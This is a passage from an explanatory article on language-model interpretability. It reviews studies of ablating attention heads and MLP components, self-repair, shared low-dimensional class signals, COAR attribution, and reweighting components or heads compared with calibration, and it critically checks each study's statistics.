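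A small drop after a removal therefore doesn't show that a component was doing nothing. To find out, we would have to compare the other components' contributions before and after the removal, which is the sum in the formula above. Keng and Sun report only accuracies, so we can't tell from their results whether L31H1 has a backup or duplicates what other heads already add.

### Many heads, one signal

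Accurate heads may also be interchangeable because they all read the same information. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues found evidence of this in Ministral 3, a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text (*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, 2026).

The model saw nine labelled images, three from each of three classes, and had to label a tenth image. The classes came from ten datasets, including flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite photographs. The labels were the made-up words "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip", so the model had to learn their meaning from the examples. It was right 82.4% of the time.

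The researchers then looked for directions in the residual stream that distinguish the classes. They used the vector $h$ at the token just before each label, where the model hasn't yet seen the label itself. For each layer, they trained a matrix $\Phi$ that turns the 3,072 entries of $h$ into 128 numbers, $z = \Phi h$. If $\mu_k$ is the average $z$ of the labelled images in class $k$, and $z_q$ belongs to the new image, the training minimises

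$$\sum_{k} \left( z_q \cdot \mu_k - \mathbb{1}[\text{the new image is in class } k] \right)^2$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The model itself stayed fixed. Training covered about 32,000 tasks, so the directions found by training $\Phi$ had to work for many kinds of image.

In layer 16, choosing the class with the largest $z_q \cdot \mu_k$ gave an accuracy of about 90%, better than the full model. The same calculation on the raw vectors was close to guessing. Most of the information lay in far fewer than 128 directions. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top \Phi$, the effective number of dimensions is

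$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This equals $n$ when $n$ directions matter equally and the rest not at all. For layer 16, it was about 10.

de Senneville and colleagues removed the top 15 directions from the residual stream after layer 16, at every token, and left the rest of each vector unchanged. Accuracy fell by 12.9 points. Removing 128 random directions cost 1.9.

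They also measured how removing the subspace affected individual heads. They counted a head's answer as the class whose labelled examples got the most attention from the last token. Once the subspace had formed, 14.77% of heads scored above 80%, but only 1.42% did after it was removed. Among induction heads, the share fell from 23.29% to 1.37%.

Most of these accurate heads seem to depend on one small set of directions. They are redundant copies of the same signal, so they don't provide independent evidence about the class and will tend to be wrong together if the signal is wrong. de Senneville and colleagues suggest that many heads can use the signal because it is compact, which lets a head compare images in about ten dimensions and keep the rest of its capacity for other work.

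The fall from 14.77% to 1.42% probably overstates the damage, because a head that drops from 81% to 79% leaves the count just like one that drops to chance. The researchers give no matching counts for the removal of random directions. Without the top 15 directions, the full model still scored about 70%, more than twice the chance level. Heads that are only moderately accurate may together preserve much of the ability.

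These scores are based on attention, so it's an open question whether good components in Chang and colleagues' sense share a signal in this way. The directions learned from images also helped separate positive from negative reviews in SST-2, which hints that they might. A direct test would be to remove such directions and measure component accuracy again. Removing L17H24 and rescoring the accurate heads above it would be a similar test for the jargon models.

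The effect of removal also depends on where in the prompt it happens. When de Senneville and colleagues removed the 15 directions only at the tokens immediately before the labels, accuracy fell by just 0.9 points. They suggest that later layers copy the information back from other text tokens. This resembles self-repair, except that the backup copy is at another position in the prompt.

### Predicting the effect of several removals

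If components can back each other up, we can't find the effect of removing several by adding up single removals. Shah and colleagues estimate it with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For one input, they remove many random sets of components and record the resulting margin each time, which here means the right label's logit minus the highest wrong one. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

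$$\text{predicted margin} = b + \sum_{i \text{ not removed}} w_i$$

COAR's score $w_i$ estimates how much the margin falls when component $i$ is removed. Direct contributions also add up to the margin, but they describe an unaltered run, while COAR's scores predict the margin when components are removed.

Shah and colleagues tested the predictions on new random sets of components in three image classifiers, where each component was a convolutional filter or a row of a weight matrix. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true margins, both for these predictions and for predictions based on single removals.

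| Model | Components | Share removed | Single removals | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 15% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 10% | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The effects of removing single components are a poor guide to what happens when several are removed together, and the predictions get worse as more components are removed. COAR predicts better, but it needs 50,000 to 200,000 altered runs for each input. The researchers report that its predictions are also accurate for language models.

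COAR can still miss a perfect backup. Suppose the margin is 1 if at least one of two components is present and 0 if both are gone. Removing either one alone has no effect, so single removals give both a score of 0. If COAR removes a random 10% of components each time, the first component matters only when the second is also missing, about one time in ten. Each therefore scores about 0.1, and the formula predicts that removing both lowers the margin by about 0.2, when it actually lowers it by 1. A low COAR score doesn't prove that a component is unnecessary, though it is better evidence than a single removal with no effect.

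### When removal helps

A component or part of one is harmful on a task if the model does better without it. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found such parts inside weight matrices, in *The Truth Is in There*. Any matrix $W$ is a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of length one and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of each piece. The researchers kept the largest pieces of selected matrices and discarded the rest, without any further training. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) from 13.1% to 24.0%. The largest gains came from MLP matrices in late layers.

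When the researchers kept only the discarded pieces, the model often produced a common word such as "the", or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong country. A consistent bias towards common words is closer to an offset than to noise, and a calibration method might correct some of it without changing the weights. The researchers searched over matrices and cut-offs to find changes that helped, so the gains don't mean that small pieces are harmful in general.

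de Senneville and colleagues saw a similar but much smaller effect with the less important of their 128 directions. Removing directions 16 to 128 raised accuracy by 1.6 points when the prompt had three examples of each class. With only one example of each, it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

Offsets may also explain an odd result in the jargon study. The medical model got notably better at identifying jargon when Keng and Sun removed from it the components that were most accurate in the general model. Its main error was calling ordinary words jargon, so removing almost any component that favoured that answer could have helped. The removed components may still have carried useful information about the words.

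Whether a part is harmful can depend on the task. de Senneville and colleagues removed their whole 128-dimensional subspace on seven further benchmarks, with two examples per class. Accuracy fell by 4 to 17 points on the three that involve classification, such as deciding whether a question about a photograph is answerable. The other four involve judging whether two things match, such as an image and its description. Accuracy rose by 3 to 6.5 points on three of these and fell by 2 on the fourth. In a matching task, the answer depends on the two things being compared, so a signal about which earlier example they resemble can push the model toward the wrong answer.

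## Can a model be improved by scaling its components up or down?

Scaling components can improve a model, mostly when it handles the prompt badly. Chang and colleagues used 24 labelled examples to learn a multiplier for each component of Llama-2-7B, which raised its average accuracy on eight tasks from 61.2% to 69.8%. But using the same examples to adjust only the model's final scores gave about three quarters of that gain. Stronger models gained less, and some did better without scaling.

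### Learning a weight for each component

Component reweighting replaces each direct contribution's usual weight of 1 with a weight learned from 12 or 24 labelled examples.

Four of the examples (three for MNLI) serve as demonstrations in the prompt, and the rest are training examples. The researchers run the model once on each training example, always with the same demonstrations, and save what each component adds to the logit of each label. Llama-2-7B has 1,056 components, so 20 training examples and two labels give 20 × 1,056 × 2 = 42,240 numbers. Training uses only these numbers, so the researchers don't have to run the language model again.

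Let $g_{j,y}(x)$ be the direct contribution of component $j$ to the logit of label $y$ on input $x$. All weights start at 1, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} -\log P_w(y\mid x) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|, \qquad P_w(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_j w_j\, g_{j,y}(x)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(\sum_j w_j\, g_{j,y'}(x)\right)}$$

The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the reweighted model gives the right labels a high probability. The second part is an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. Chang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for every task and model because they had no spare examples for tuning it.

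Training the weights takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. At test time the model reads only the short prompt, and the extra work is multiplying and adding fewer than 2,000 contributions per label. Putting all 24 examples in the prompt would slow down every answer much more. The weights are applied after the model has run, so self-repair can't interfere.

### Six steps of training

Take the invented components A, B and C from the earlier example, where A is good, B is bad and C always favours "negative". Their sum classified all four reviews as negative. For two labels, write $m_j(x_k)$ for the margin of component $j$ on review $k$, and let $y_k$ be +1 or −1 for the right label. While a weight is positive, one training step changes it by

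$$\Delta w_j = \eta\left(\sum_k e_k\, y_k\, m_j(x_k) - \lambda\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $e_k$ is the probability that the reweighted model currently gives the wrong label. Reviews that the model gets wrong therefore count most. With the study's values of $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and all four reviews used in every step, the weights and total margins change as follows:

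| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.00, −1.00 | −2.10, −2.40 |
| After 1 step | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.90 | −0.76, −0.78 | −1.99, −2.30 |
| After 6 steps | 1.36 | 0.82 | 0.52 | +0.20, +0.06 | −1.60, −1.97 |

After six steps, all four answers are right. C's weight falls the most because C pushes both positive reviews, which have the large errors, towards the wrong label. Most of the improvement comes from removing C's offset, and adding a constant to the total would have had the same effect.

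### A penalty that pulls towards zero

The $\lambda$ term subtracts 0.005 from every positive weight at each step, whether or not the component is harmful. If a component makes no difference on the training examples, its weight would fall from 1 to 0 in 200 steps. Chang and colleagues chose the penalty to make many weights zero. A penalty on $|w_j - 1|$ would keep that component's weight at 1.

Shrinking every weight by the same factor wouldn't change any predictions, because all the margins would shrink together. The risk is that a component may look irrelevant on 20 training examples and still matter for other inputs.

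The weights also greatly outnumber the training examples, so many different sets of weights could fit the examples perfectly. Starting the weights at 1 and stopping training early both keep the result close to the original sum. The researchers used the training examples to decide when to stop, so they had no direct check for overfitting.

### Results with 24 examples

The table gives average accuracies over the eight tasks, in per cent. The short prompt contains three or four demonstrations. Calibration and reweighting use the same short prompt and learn from the remaining examples.

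| Model | Short prompt | 24 demonstrations | Calibration | Reweighting | Calibration's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 76% |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 | 75% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 84% |

Reweighting beats a prompt with all 24 demonstrations by 6.0, 2.2, 5.1 and 1.6 points. Mistral's 5.1-point gain is partly due to the long prompt, which lowers its accuracy on ARC-Easy from 79.8% to 68.8%. Reweighting beats the short prompt by only 2.8 points on Mistral. With 12 labelled examples instead of 24, the averages for reweighting are at most one point lower.

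On Llama-2-7B, the largest gains are on AGNews and SST-2, where accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, and on MNLI, where it barely did. On AGNews, reweighting raises accuracy from 70.0% to 88.1% and cuts the standard deviation between prompts from 19.9 points to 2.1, so it must recover most of the accuracy lost with the template that has the extra line break. Accuracy on ARC-Easy also varies a lot between prompts, but reweighting only raises it from 57.5% to 58.8% and leaves the standard deviation at 13.6 points.

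Chang and colleagues also applied the method to the copy of Llama-2-7B with random weights. The reweighted copy scored 51.4% on SST-2 and 25.0% on ARC-Easy, about the same as guessing. The gains on the trained model therefore depend on what its components learned in pretraining, not just on fitting a thousand weights.

### How much of this is calibration?

The calibration method multiplies the model's probability for each label by a learned weight $v_y$ and applies softmax again. The label with the largest product wins. As long as the weights are positive, this is also the label with the largest value of

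$$\text{logit}_y + \log v_y$$

The method only adds a constant to each label's logit, so it can correct offsets but not noise. It provides 75 to 84% of the gain, which suggests that offsets were the main problem.

Calibration also weakens the case that single components have abilities the full model lacks. On average, the calibrated full model matches the best component on Llama-2-13B and beats it on the other three models. Calibration uses only about 20 training examples, while picking the best component took 2,000. On MNLI, calibration raises Llama-2-7B from near chance to 46.4%, level with its best component. The model's outputs already contained that much information about the task, but a bias toward some labels hid it.

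Reweighting still does better than calibration on average. Nearly all of its lead comes from two tasks, shown here in percentage points:

| Model | AGNews | MNLI | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.7 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.8 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 2.1 | 2.6 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 1.4 | −0.08 |

Reweighting may lead on these two tasks because it reduces noise. Both have more than two labels, which gives the components' contributions more ways to conflict. But ARC-Easy also has four labels, and reweighting has no consistent advantage there.

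The calibration method may also not have found the best constants. Applying softmax to probabilities flattens them, so with four labels and all weights at 1, even a model that is certain of its answer gets a calibrated probability of only 0.48. Training can then reduce the loss by raising the weights in general, as well as by correcting a bias. On AGNews, the calibrated Llama-2-7B still has a standard deviation of 11.8 points between prompts, so it probably still does badly with the worst template. A better comparison would learn the constants directly on the logits and then check how much reweighting adds.

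### Is the lead over calibration reliable?

Chang and colleagues compared reweighting with calibration using a paired t-test for each model, on 120 pairs of accuracies (15 prompts on each of eight tasks). With 24 examples, the p-values range from 0.0001 to 0.025. With 12 examples, the highest p-value is 0.047, for Mistral.

All eight p-values are below 0.05, but the tests are one-tailed, which halves them. A two-tailed test would put Mistral's result with 12 examples at 0.094. The 120 pairs also aren't independent, because the same five sets of examples appear in all three templates, and a large lead on AGNews counts 15 times.

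Counting each task once leaves only eight pairs per model. With 24 examples, the t-values are between 1.1 and 1.8, below the 1.9 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-tailed test. Reweighting probably beats this form of calibration on some of these tasks, but the results don't show that it would on a new task.

### Scaling heads while the model runs

Attention Head Reweighting (AHR), the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, learns one number per head and applies it during the run. If $a_h(x)$ is what head $h$ would normally add to the residual stream $x$, the attention part of a layer becomes

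$$x + \sum_h (1+\beta_h)\,a_h(x)$$

Every $\beta_h$ starts at 0. A value of 1 doubles the head's output, and a value of −1 removes it. AHR leaves the MLP layers unchanged. Later components receive the altered residual stream, so AHR can use a head's indirect effects, while component reweighting can use only direct ones.

The training loss is the cross-entropy of the answer plus the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\sum_h |\beta_h|^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2$$

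This penalty pulls each $\beta_h$ towards 0, where the multiplier is 1. A head that doesn't matter on the training examples therefore keeps its normal strength.

Training takes more computation than in component reweighting, because the researchers have to run the model again after every change to the multipliers and trace each multiplier's effect through the later layers. After training, they can multiply each head's block of the output matrix by $1+\beta_h$, so the model runs as fast as before.

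Oikarinen and colleagues compared AHR with three fine-tuning methods that train a limited number of parameters. LoRA keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. AdaLoRA is a variant that determines during training where the corrections should be larger. Like AHR, IA3 rescales internal values, but it has a separate multiplier for each entry of certain vectors instead of one for each head.

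| Model | AHR | LoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 307,200 | 614,496 | 537,600 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 106,496 | 213,056 | 147,456 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 286,720 | 573,552 | 286,720 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 479,232 | 958,608 | 626,688 |

All four methods were trained on prompts with ten labelled examples in a row, and the model's error was counted on each answer. In a test on two of the datasets, this improved accuracy by about 10 points over training on one example at a time.

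### Results on six datasets

The six tasks were SST-2, AGNews, recognising the emotion in a tweet, detecting phishing from a web address, detecting toxic comments, and detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). These are the average accuracies over the four models, in per cent, with ten random choices of training examples:

| Training examples | AHR | LoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 |
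|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.95 | 68.27 | 71.22 | 67.88 |
| 20 | 77.69 | 73.62 | 75.55 | 73.14 |
| 30 | 79.83 | 77.32 | 77.47 | 77.83 |
| 50 | 81.34 | 80.70 | 80.03 | 79.81 |
| 100 | 82.68 | 83.05 | 82.70 | 81.27 |

AHR leads by 3.7 points with ten examples, and LoRA is slightly ahead with 100. Oikarinen and colleagues report that other methods outperform AHR from about 300 examples onward. We would expect this if having few parameters limits overfitting when there are few examples, but limits what the model can learn when there are more.

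The main comparison leaves out an important alternative, plain prompting, which means putting the ten examples in the prompt without any training. In the study's detailed results, plain prompting averages 72.3% over the same models and datasets. This is better than all three fine-tuning baselines, so AHR's lead over the best alternative is 2.7 points rather than 3.7.

That lead comes entirely from the two weaker models:

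| Model | Plain prompt, 10 examples | AHR, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54.5 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 81.8 |

On the two stronger models, plain prompting wins 10 of 12 comparisons. The settings for AHR could include zero training steps, which would have left a model unchanged. But with only ten examples, the researchers had to choose the settings by cross-validation with two held-out examples at a time, too few to detect a harmful change reliably.

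With 100 examples, AHR and plain prompting perform roughly equally on the stronger models (84.7% and 84.6% on Llama-3.2-3B, 85.6% and 85.1% on Qwen3-8B). AHR might still be preferable, since including 100 examples in the prompt slows every answer.

### Which heads does AHR scale up?

A few heads can account for much of the improvement. Oikarinen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100 phishing examples with an L1 penalty ($p = 1$), which sets many of the $\beta_h$ to zero. Changing one of the model's 512 heads raised accuracy by about 2 points, and changing five raised it by about 4.

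The researchers then looked at which heads changed most on SST-2, AGNews, the emotion task and phishing. Heads L15H14 and L15H3 had large positive values of $\beta_h$ on all four. Removing both heads lowered the average accuracy on these tasks from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling both raised it to 71.7%. The researchers altered no other heads in this test, so the result supports the view that these two help with in-context learning in general. But the gain from doubling them is small, and they were chosen using the same four datasets.

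General heads like these may explain why training on phishing also affects performance on other tasks. With ten examples, the three baselines made the 1-billion-parameter model worse on phishing and on the other three tasks, while AHR did not. With 30 examples, AHR slightly improved performance on the other tasks.

Most of the other altered heads changed on only one dataset. L14H11 was the only head that AHR scaled up substantially for phishing but not for the other datasets. At the last token, it attends only to the word "Phishing" in the demonstrations' labels, whatever the new web address is. On the other datasets, its attention follows no clear pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the head specialises in detecting phishing-related inputs.

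A simpler explanation is that the head raises the logit of "Phishing" by about the same amount on every input. Scaling it up would then just recalibrate the balance between the two labels. The attention pattern fits this explanation at least as well, because a head that detected phishing should respond differently to legitimate addresses. The head's output could still vary usefully between inputs, so measuring its margin on both kinds of address would help to distinguish the two explanations. The study has no calibration baseline, so it's unclear how much of the gain on any dataset comes from recalibration.

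### Reweighting a medical model

In their study of medical jargon, Keng and Sun applied component reweighting to the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to UltraMedical, the version fine-tuned on medical text. They used far more labelled data than Chang and colleagues, with 1,200 training examples for identifying jargon and 4,183 for choosing definitions. These are the accuracies in per cent:

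| Model | Definitions: before | after | Jargon: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.1 | 76.9 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| UltraMedical | 74.1 | 74.2 | 53.1 | 56.1 |

The study's text reports gains on definitions of under 0.2%, but its table shows a gain of 0.8 points for the general model. Either gain is small enough to be due to chance.

Only the medical model's gain on jargon is statistically significant (p = 0.01). It closes about half of the original 5.7-point gap between the two models. UltraMedical had been labeling too many ordinary words as jargon. Reweighting corrected 270 of these errors but caused 146 new ones in which the model missed real jargon. That is a net gain of 124 answers, but the overall gain of 3 points equals only about 90 answers on this test set, so some other answers must have become worse.

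Head L30H27 and the MLP in layer 29 lost the most weight, falling to almost zero in the medical model and to 0.39 and 0.27 in the general model. Keng and Sun explain that these components favour the answer "jargon" and that medical fine-tuning had amplified this preference. The general model made both kinds of error about equally often, so weakening the same components removed useful information without correcting a bias.

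This explanation fits the errors, but it also suggests that calibration might have worked as well. A model that labels too many words as jargon may only need a higher cut-off, which Keng and Sun didn't test. In their two examples, the ordinary words "addiction" and "tablet", the medical model's margin in favour of jargon was about 2. After reweighting, both margins round to 0.0, so the model only just classified the words correctly.

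The two components are not bad in general. On the definitions task, L30H27 alone scores 71.0% in the general model, and the MLP layer 74.5%. So their weights on the jargon task shouldn't carry over to other tasks, even ones about the same medical terms.

The jargon prompt also always lists "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B, so a component biased towards the letter A would look like one biased towards jargon. Keng and Sun swapped the options to check the full models, and UltraMedical's accuracy barely changed (53.9% instead of 53.1%). But that can't rule out a bias towards the letter, because a model that always answered "A" would score 50% in either order. Learning the weights again with the options swapped would show whether L30H27 still loses its weight.
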